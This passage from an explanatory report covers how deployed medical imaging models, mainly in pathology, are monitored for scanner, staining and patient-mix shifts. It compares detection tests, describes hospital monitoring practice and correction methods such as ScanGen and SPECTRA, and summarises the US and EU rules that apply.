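| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 11% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Only the lowest usable image quality | Classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 8% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Women only | Classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 8% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

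The change in image quality is the most similar of these shifts to a new scanner. The classifier detected it in fewer than half of the samples of 50 images, even after training on 1,000 new images. When the change was so extreme that a doctor could not interpret the new images, the classifier detected the shift every time with just 100 training images and about 50 test images from each setting.

Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs need no training images from the new setting. With 100 images, they always detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases, and with about 50, they always detected the shift to uninterpretable images. They were less sensitive to most of the other shifts.

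Koch and colleagues stress that a detected shift isn't necessarily harmful, and their results show that the answer can depend heavily on the measure. The model's accuracy at recognizing retinopathy that needs a specialist's attention was 90% among patients with other eye diseases and 94% among those without. But it found 82% of such cases in the first group and only 58% in the second, so a clinic worried about missed disease would be unlikely to consider the shift harmful.

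#### An alarm during the pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring shift using 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group, and a model for detecting 14 findings. They compared samples of 500 images from different periods, using MMD on a combination of image embeddings and model outputs.

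The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay, while the average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to notice changes in the data. But the stable AUC doesn't prove that the change was harmless, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and an average over that many can hide a decline in one of them. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers note that a shift can affect such labels too.

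The results for the simulated shifts are p-values rather than detection rates. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when half of the new sample was drawn only from men. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once that share reached 40%. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Adding 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% of patients over 65.

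#### Can an alarm track performance?

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) report a closer relation between shift and performance. They adapted a chest X-ray model from Stanford to a Spanish hospital and monitored it on 11,509 images from 2014. Their system compares patient and scan information (such as age and viewing angle), image features and model outputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values and a chi-square test for categories. The p-values were noisy, so the researchers combined the sizes of the differences into a single score instead.

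When researchers simulated damaging shifts, this score agreed with changes in the AUC. This doesn't show that every alarm in a hospital would mean a loss of accuracy. In early 2014, the Spanish hospital also began replacing software-generated labels with radiologists' labels, which alone could have changed the measured AUC.

Input alarms do sometimes coincide with worse model performance. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023), a classifier-based test flagged X-rays from a different manufacturer's equipment, and the model's AUC was lower on them. Together with the Philips hospital in Camelyon17, this result suggests that an input alarm is a reason to check a model's accuracy rather than assume it has fallen.

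### Fewer cancers, or more missed cancers?

Outputs are closer to the diagnosis than embeddings are, but they respond to prevalence as well as to image quality. Suppose a model finds 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 2% of benign cores. At first, half of 1,000 cores contain cancer. Two different changes then have the same effect on the number of positive results:

| | Cores with cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive results | Cancers missed |
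|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 475 | 10 | 485 | 25 |
| Fewer patients have cancer | 300 | 285 | 14 | 299 | 15 |
| A new scanner hides cancers | 500 | 289 | 10 | 299 | 211 |

The laboratory sees positive results drop from 485 to 299 in both cases, but the model works as well as ever in one and misses 42% of the cancers in the other. The full distribution of scores might help tell the cases apart if the missed cancers scored just below the threshold, but not if the new scanner made them look like ordinary benign tissue.

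Adjusting for known differences between patients is one partial remedy. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) did this for age and sex in a simulation of chest X-ray monitoring. However, two groups of the same age and sex can still differ in how common a disease is.

Roschewitz and colleagues try to separate the two causes by using outputs and embeddings together. Their procedure has five steps:

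1. Compare the old and new outputs with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, and the embeddings with MMD. Continue only if there is a significant difference.
2. Estimate the new share of each diagnosis from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the old cases to match these shares.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If they still differ, conclude that the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence has changed as well.

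The researchers tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, with reference sets of 1,000 to 4,000 images. With 250 mammography examinations (1,000 images), the output test detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while tests on embeddings from trained networks detected at least 80%. But the output test was much better at detecting changes in prevalence.

Embeddings from networks trained without labels, even those trained only on everyday photographs, detected subtle changes better than embeddings from networks trained to classify. Many pathology foundation models are trained without labels, so their embeddings should suit this task, although Roschewitz and colleagues did not test on tissue slides.

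With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 89% of shifts in scanner or image source. The 89% average includes mammography results based on 250 examinations. When both kinds of shift occurred together, the procedure identified 85% of these combined shifts with 1,000 images. Its accuracy was generally lower with fewer images.

Step 2 is a weakness of the procedure, because it assumes that the model responds to cancer and benign tissue as it did before. In the third row of the table, a model with its old error rates would produce 299 positive results if 300 cores contained cancer, so the procedure would estimate a cancer share of 30% instead of 50%. The resampled outputs would then match the new ones, and the procedure could conclude that both the images and the prevalence had changed, even though only the images had changed, because of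 the scanner. A laboratory that corrected the outputs for this supposed fall in prevalence could make the missed cancers even harder to find.

### Changes that the model ignores

An embedding can change without changing the model's answer. In many networks, the last layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If an output depends only on the sum of two of these numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the embedding but not the output.

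Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used this property to test what the alarms respond to. They worked with two chest X-ray models whose embeddings contain 1,024 numbers. The last layer has only 18 outputs, so the embedding can move in more than 1,000 independent directions without changing any of them. They shifted the embeddings of 2,000 images in such a direction. An MMD test on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six versions of the experiment, although the predictions were as accurate as before. A test on the outputs raised no alarms.

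They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise or changing the contrast. With 200 old and 200 new images, the embedding test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%. Typically, about 87% of the squared change in an embedding was in directions that did not affect the five outputs under study.

Laboratories still have reason to monitor embeddings. Badea and colleagues tested which signals could predict the damage from a kind of alteration that had not been used to build the prediction rule. A shift in the average output probability best predicted worsening of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. MMD on the embeddings was better at predicting losses in AUC. Stable outputs therefore don't prove that a model is safe, and the best signal depends on which kind of error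 matters to the laboratory.

The alterations were artificial, and the two models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept the models and disclosed this. Two other models with AUCs of about 0.77 showed the same contrast between embedding and output alarms. With these models, the researchers also changed the embeddings by the smallest amount that would raise every output by a chosen constant. The larger constants worsened the Brier score and always triggered the output test, but never the embedding test.

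### How a model becomes confidently wrong

Falling confidence is a useful warning only if unfamiliar images move the scores towards 0.5. Nothing in an ordinary classifier guarantees this. A typical model adds up weighted evidence to a total s and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The further s is from zero, the more confident the prediction, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Suppose a cancer has s = 2.94, which gives a cancer probability of 0.95, and a benign core has s = −2.94, which gives 0.05. A new scanner then lowers every total by 6:

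| | Probability before | Probability after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Benign core | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model now misses the cancer, yet its average confidence has risen from 0.90 to about 0.95. The AUC would not reveal the failure either. A test on the whole distribution of outputs would detect the change, but the laboratory might mistake it for a drop in the number of cancers.

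A test that compares the distribution of a model's scores before and after a change can miss a harmful shift. If a new stain made 20 cancers look benign and 20 benign cores look like cancer, the overall distribution of scores could stay exactly the same while the model made 40 more errors.

A model that relies on hospital signatures is especially prone to confident errors. In BIFOLD's example, such a model confidently classified a malignant patch as normal. Guan and Zhou's two hospitals happened not to include a case like this, so we can't tell from their results how often a check for falling confidence would miss a harmful shift.

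### Which signals suit a few dozen slides?

None of these signals can reliably reveal harm at a new laboratory from a few dozen slides. Embeddings may be enough to detect the shift, because hospital signatures are so strong in pathology, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. The classifier test can work with about 50 test images if the change is obvious, but it also needs 100 or more training images. Detectron can work with as few as ten images, but only if the laboratory can train new models.

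The model's outputs are the most practical signal in a small sample, because the laboratory already has them and they relate directly to the decisions. With about 50 cases, however, a large change in the share of benign cores can raise an alarm by itself. A laboratory should therefore respond to an alarm by obtaining some diagnoses, and should not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model still works.

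Unlabelled images are usually much easier to collect than diagnoses, so the laboratory can collect more than a few dozen. If it scans 100 cores a day, it will have 500 within a week, about the number with which Roschewitz and colleagues could usually identify the type of shift. Several cores from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

If only the scanner has changed, scanning the same slides on both the old and new scanners requires far fewer slides than comparing separate samples. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two scans, about 57 slides would be enough to detect a fall of 0.05 in confidence with 80% power. The laboratory can also count how many of the model's answers change between scans. Archived slides already have diagnoses, so the laboratory can use them to check directly whether the new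 scanner leads to more errors.

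## How are deployed models watched, and what should follow an alarm?

A laboratory can rescan old slides when it knows its scanner is about to change, but to notice unannounced changes it has to monitor the model in daily use. Geneva University Hospitals has diagnosed from digital slides since 2019 and scans more than 230,000 a year. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital introduced one of its own tools and now monitors it.

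### A tool for finding stomach bacteria

HPyloriDet searches stomach biopsies for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer. It analyses slides stained with an antibody against the bacterium rather than with H&E. It shows the pathologist the 20 image patches most likely to contain bacteria, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis. It has been in validated routine use since March 2025 and processes about 100 slides a week.

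The team set its acceptance criteria before the final tests:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 20 patches shows bacteria on every positive slide | No positive slide missed |
| Pathologists' average confidence in the tool is at least 2.7 out of 3 | 2.93 |
| Pathologists reach a diagnosis faster | 26.7 seconds instead of 36.2 |
| Average analysis time is below 5 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds |
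| Both of the hospital's scanner models lead to the same diagnosis | Comparable outputs |

The last survey covered 172 slides, 33 of them positive. The tool found all 33, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The survey's criteria also excluded slides with known problems, such as blur, so the result applies only to slides that suit the tool.

Confidence ratings in two earlier surveys were only 2.5 and 2.6, mainly because of false alarms. The team added HistoQC, a program that detects artefacts, and retrained the model on patches that pathologists had corrected. Control tissue also produced a false positive on 5 to 10% of slides unless the software excluded it. Technicians put this tissue, which is known to contain the bacterium, beside the patient's tissue to check the stain.

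The hospital now monitors the tool in three ways:

1. Every quarter, and after events such as a scanner software update, staff check the tool's output on four representative slides per scanner model.
2. HistoQC continuously tracks slide quality, including scanning artefacts and unusual staining.
3. Software tracks the ratio of positive to negative results, and the distribution of scores within each group.

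Testing four slides can reveal a gross failure but little else. If a change caused the model to give the wrong answer on 10% of slides, it would still get all four right 66% of the time.

Separating the scores of positive and negative slides helps distinguish a change in patients from a change in images. If infections become more common, the ratio of positive to negative slides changes, but the scores within each group should stay roughly the same. If the stain gets weaker, the scores of positive slides should fall. Some will drop below the threshold and be counted as negative, which also changes the ratio, so the laboratory has to look at the ratio and both distributions together.

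Janowczyk and colleagues suggest applying the control rules that laboratories already use for blood tests. One common rule raises an alarm when nine measurements in a row fall on the same side of the usual average. In a stable process, any given set of nine consecutive measurements does this only 0.4% of the time, so the rule can detect a small, lasting change that never produces an extreme value.

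### A simulated monitoring service

FAMOS, the chest X-ray system of Luis and colleagues, combines more signals, but the study was a simulation. The researchers ran two commercial AI applications on 898 old X-rays at one British hospital group and 564 at another. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

FAMOS detects unusual images by comparing their embeddings. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, and most of these showed poor positioning, an implant or an artefact. The number flagged doesn't measure image quality, because the researchers set the limit slightly above the level that 90% of the X-rays stayed below. A limit set this way would flag almost a tenth of any collection.

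For the applications' outputs, FAMOS uses a CUSUM chart, a running total of evidence for a change. It first estimates from a baseline period the probability p that an application will report a certain finding in a patient of a given age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, it then updates the total after each X-ray:

- if the application reports the finding, add ln(2 / (1 + p))
- if it does not, subtract ln(1 + p)

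With p = 0.1, a positive result adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while 10% of results are positive. If the odds double, about 18% are positive and the total rises by about 0.03 per X-ray. If we set the alarm limit at 3 for illustration, detection would take roughly 100 X-rays.

The charts raised four alarms, three for one application and one for the other. All four may be false, because each chart had a 5% false-alarm risk and the researchers ran separate charts for increases and decreases in every finding. If each application reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and, on average, four false alarms.

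FAMOS also tracks how often doctors and other readers accept the AI's answer. This rate did not increase at one site, but at the other it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. Luis and colleagues note that the rise could reflect either justified trust or automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. No individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit.

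Automation bias would undermine any check that relies on routine diagnoses. If a pathologist sees the model's answer first and tends to accept it, the reference diagnosis will agree with the model even when the model is wrong. True-label p-values would then look normal even after a harmful shift. Janowczyk and colleagues therefore recommend that a qualified person reread the monitoring cases without the tool's help.

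The platform used in the simulation deleted raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second site's records, so the image and output results come from the first site only. A laboratory that deletes its scores this quickly can't investigate a change it notices two months later.

### How often do deployed models drift?

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often deployed pathology models drift. Janowczyk and colleagues do not describe any drift detected by the Geneva checks, and the FAMOS alarms came from old images. Luis and colleagues cite the methods of monitoring programmes at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the healthcare company Unilabs, but not a rate of drift.

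Luis and colleagues say that hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, which can miss a gradual decline. A lack of reported cases would therefore not show that drift is rare.

### Testing a new scanner before using it

Janowczyk and colleagues treat a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive revalidation. If the laboratory replaces a scanner with another of the same model, they consider it enough to compare the colours of a reference slide and check that the tool's outputs stay within preset limits.

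A common measure of colour difference is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. If a spot measures (60, 30, −20) on one scanner and (58, 33, −18) on the other, ΔE is √17, or about 4.1. A small ΔE says nothing about blur or compression, so the laboratory also has to compare the model's outputs.

For a new scanner model, the test could work like this:

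1. Choose stored slides with known diagnoses, preferably one per patient, that the developer did not use for training or calibration. Include difficult cases and every diagnosis that matters. Decide how many changed answers are acceptable.
2. Scan every slide on both scanners within a few days, rather than reuse archived scans, to keep fading out of the comparison. Scan some slides twice on the old scanner to measure its ordinary variation.
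3. Compare the paired scores. Look at the average difference, the scores near the threshold and the number of changed answers.
4. Compute the conformal p-values of the true labels for both sets of scans, and test each set against the calibration set. If the old scans fail too, the chosen slides are unusual and the test can't isolate the scanner's effect.
5. Decide, then run both scanners in parallel for a while before retiring the old one.

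In step 3, only slides that the model gets right on one scanner and wrong on the other help show which scanner is better. Suppose switching to the new scanner turns seven correct answers into errors and one error into a correct answer. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time. This isn't conclusive evidence of harm, but it doesn't prove that the scanners are equivalent either.

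The pattern of changes should guide the decision:

| Result | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Scores and answers agree within the limits | Switch, and continue to monitor |
| All scores shift, but their order barely changes | Set a new threshold and test it on other slides |
| The model ranks some cancers below benign tissue that it used to rank lower | Keep the model off the new scanner until a correction passes the same test |

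### Why gradual staining changes need new cases

Rescanning stored slides can't reveal a change in staining, because they still carry the old stain. A technician can stain a new section from a stored tissue block by the current method, but this uses up some of the block.

Janowczyk and colleagues say that when accredited laboratories introduce a new staining machine, protocol or reagent, they should test every tool that depends on the slides. Other changes, such as a slow shift in section thickness, have no clear start date. To check for these, the laboratory needs recent cases with new reference diagnoses. Four randomly chosen cases a week would provide about 50 per quarter.

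Monitoring should compare each month's cases with a fixed reference period, not just with the previous month. If the average score for cancers falls by 0.01 a month, no two neighbouring months will look very different, but after ten months the average will have fallen by 0.10.

### Quick responses to an alarm

#### Suspend the model

The safest immediate response is to stop using the model's answers and let pathologists read the cases. In Geneva this adds little work, because pathologists read every slide anyway. If the measured saving of 9.5 seconds holds for all slides, suspending the tool for a week would add about 16 minutes to their work. Suspending a model that clears cases without a pathologist would add far more. Janowczyk and colleagues also warn that pathologists who rely on a tool may lose some of their own skill, which would make this fallback less safe.

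A laboratory can also suspend the model only for the affected scanner or type of case. Having pathologists review only the cases that the conformal predictor flags is riskier after an alarm, because the predictor's error guarantee may no longer hold for the cases it doesn't flag.

Meanwhile, staff can look for the cause. Janowczyk and colleagues advise correcting the staining, scanning or data handling before changing the model. Repairing a faulty staining machine also helps pathologists and every other tool that uses its slides.

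#### Reset the threshold or calibration set

If the scores still rank cases in the same order, a new threshold may be enough, but setting it with only a few local cases leaves considerable uncertainty. MSIntuit's developer, for example, uses 30 known positive slides. If the threshold is set just below the second-lowest score, the tool misses one of the 30, and its long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

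Replacing the conformal calibration set with local cases can make the prediction sets valid again, as it did in the Camelyon17 experiment with 1,000 new images. But if the model has become worse at separating cancer from benign tissue, more cases will go to a pathologist.

Recalibration also needs enough cases of each diagnosis. For 99% confidence, a class-wise predictor needs at least 99 cancers, which again means about 340 cores at Stavanger's share of cancers.

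#### Align the scores without diagnoses

Roschewitz and colleagues proposed unsupervised prediction alignment, which uses the distribution of a model's outputs to correct for a change in how the images were acquired. The simplest such correction replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank. If a new scanner multiplies every score by 0.6, the correction turns 0.57 back into 0.95, and the old threshold works again.

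Alignment assumes that the mix of diagnoses has not changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 cores, the model originally gave 485 positive results. If only 300 of 1,000 cores from a new group of patients contain cancer, alignment would still produce about 485 positives, and at least 185 of them would be false alarms. Alignment also keeps the order of the new scores, so it cannot correct the error when the new scanner makes a cancer look more benign than benign tissue.

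### Correcting the image

A laboratory can calculate a colour correction for a scanner by scanning a slide with patches of known colour and comparing the measured colours with the known ones. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* reported that this improved a prostate model's grading and probability calibration. However, the correction doesn't restore detail lost to blur or remove differences in staining.

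Stain normalization adjusts the colours of each tissue image instead. A typical method first converts the brightness I of each pixel to optical density,

D = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

where I₀ is the brightness of clear glass. Density is roughly proportional to the amount of dye, so the software can estimate how much hematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains. It then adjusts both to match a reference image. If hematoxylin is only 80% as dense as in the reference, the software multiplies its density by 1.25. A pure hematoxylin pixel that let through 10% of the light would then let through 5.6%.

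Normalization could also remove a real biological difference. A slide may be pale because the stain is weak or because the tissue contains few nuclei, and the software would darken it in both cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes this risk of losing diagnostic colour information and adds that normalization does not directly address differences in optics, resolution or compression. Normalization has to happen before the foundation model processes the image, so it can't correct stored embeddings.

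### Teaching a model to ignore the scanner

Paired rescans can be used for training as well as testing. A developer shows the model two scans of the same tissue and penalizes differences between its outputs. A second penalty is needed to prevent the model from eliminating those differences by giving every image the same embedding.

#### ScanGen

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* introduced ScanGen, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small network to transform its embeddings. For each training example, the penalty is

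(1 − α) · d_same² + α · max(0, r − d_different)²

Here d_same is the distance between two scans of one specimen on different scanners, and d_different is the distance between two specimens on the same scanner. The value r is the separation that different specimens should reach, and α sets the balance between the two goals. With α = 0.2, r = 1, d_same = 0.3 and d_different = 0.6, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.104. The network can reduce it by moving the two scans closer together or the two specimens farther apart.

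The researchers trained ScanGen on 54 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices, while training the same network to predict EGFR mutations from other slides. They then tested it on 224 further specimens, measuring variation as the standard deviation of a specimen's raw outputs across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Variation without ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen |
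|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Variation fell for every model, by 8 to 69%, and the AUC rose slightly, but for Prov-GigaPath the variation between 20× and 40× scans increased by 11%.

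The measure of variation falls if every output rises by the same amount. For example, if a specimen's raw outputs are 0.4 and 0.6 on two scanners, adding 1 to both cuts the measure to a third of its value, although the outputs still differ by 0.2. Some of the reported gains could therefore come from a general shift in the outputs. The share of specimens that get the same answer on every scanner would be easier to interpret.

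Training on three scanner types reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The choice of scanners also mattered, and the least successful combinations included two similar Leica Aperio scanners more often than any other pair.

#### Training on the final score

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*. They used eight foundation models, which they also left unchanged, and 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients with colorectal cancer. When training the models that predict survival, they penalized differences between paired scans in both the embeddings and the final scores.

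They tested these models on 2,875 patients with two slides each. A British laboratory cut, stained and scanned one slide from each patient. A Norwegian laboratory stained the other, slightly thicker slide and scanned it on five devices. The test therefore covered differences between laboratories as well as scanners, although the training penalties compared scans of the same section.

With ordinary training, two images of a patient's tumour received the same predicted outcome class in about 75 to 91% of comparisons, depending on the foundation model. With the penalties, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight foundation models. Survival predictions also became significantly more accurate for every foundation model except Virchow2. In a second task, predicting lymph node spread in early colorectal cancer, the average AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement from 80% to 97%.

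The penalty on the final scores produced most of the gain in consistency. But accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, probably because the model could reduce it by making all its predictions more alike. The best strength ranged from 7.5 to 150 across tasks and foundation models, so developers need separate data to choose it.

Henriksen and colleagues suggest that the wider spread of scores after their training indicates better probability calibration. A wider spread alone isn't evidence of that. They would have to compare the predicted probabilities with patient outcomes.

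#### SPECTRA

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* presents SPECTRA, a method that changes the foundation model itself. SPECTRA adds trainable components equal to less than 5% of the model's parameters and trains them on PLISM, the collection with many combinations of stain and scanner.

The training task is a harder version of the tile-matching test described earlier. In each step, the model must match 900 tissue locations, instead of 256, between two combinations of stain and scanner.

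SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven foundation models tested. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.84 and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.91. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. Better evidence comes from 38 other classification tasks, where each model's average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

However, average probability calibration got worse for four of the seven models, and for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h the change exceeded the variation between training runs. The researchers measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 images and classifies 85 correctly, the gap for that group is 5 percentage points.

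The largest increase, from 8.4 to 23.4 points, occurred with UNI2-h on a set of breast images, although its classifications there improved slightly. That set had only 132 test images, so the estimate is rough. Still, a laboratory that uses a fixed probability threshold would have to recheck that threshold after such an update, even if the new model ranks cases better.

SPECTRA also made the models worse at one large task, telling apart 32 classes of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. In that collection each hospital code belongs to one cancer type, so a model that can recognize the hospital has a clue to the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether SPECTRA removed this shortcut or useful information about the tissue.

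*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports a similar result for ten models, with the average robustness index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. The authors found no trade-off with performance, but probability calibration improved for five models and worsened for five. UNI2-h became better calibrated with this method and worse calibrated with SPECTRA, so greater robustness doesn't seem to require worse calibration. Other groups can't readily investigate the reason because, according to the SPECTRA paper, the other method's training data and procedure remain undisclosed.

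Either kind of update changes every embedding, so the developer has to retrain the classifier that uses them, set new thresholds and build a new conformal calibration set.

### Correcting a scan from the slide itself

Hou and Huang designed SlideRuler to correct embeddings using only one scan of a slide. It uses regions of the slide outside the region of interest as controls. For each control, it finds similar regions in a bank of images from a reference scanner and measures how the control differs from them. A formula learned from paired rescans converts these differences into a correction for the region of interest.

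On 48 slides from five scanners, the method reduced the average distance to the reference scanner's embeddings by 16 to 39%. Most of this improvement came from general knowledge of scanner effects, since it remained when the researchers substituted controls from unrelated slides on the same scanner. Information from the slide itself accounted for only 6 to 9% of the improvement. For one of the two foundation models, a simpler correction brought the embeddings closer to the reference on average than the method did.

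Prostate biopsies pose an additional problem because the proposed version needs enough benign tissue as a control. Even with dense sampling, only 58 of 105 scans had the required 16 regions each of benign glands and supporting tissue. Hou and Huang had too few suitable patients to test the effect on grading, so it is not yet known whether the method would prevent wrong diagnoses.

### What do the rules require?

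In Geneva, any change to a validated tool, including a correction, leads to new tests and documentation. Janowczyk and colleagues explain that accredited laboratories must monitor their tools, and must check them internally at regular intervals if no external quality programme is available. A tool with US Food and Drug Administration approval or a European CE mark still needs a local test before clinical use.

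In the United States, section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer seek advance authorization for a plan of future changes. Updates that follow the authorized plan need no new application. Other changes generally need one if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/746 requires manufacturers of diagnostic tests, including software, to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems and requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*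 (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
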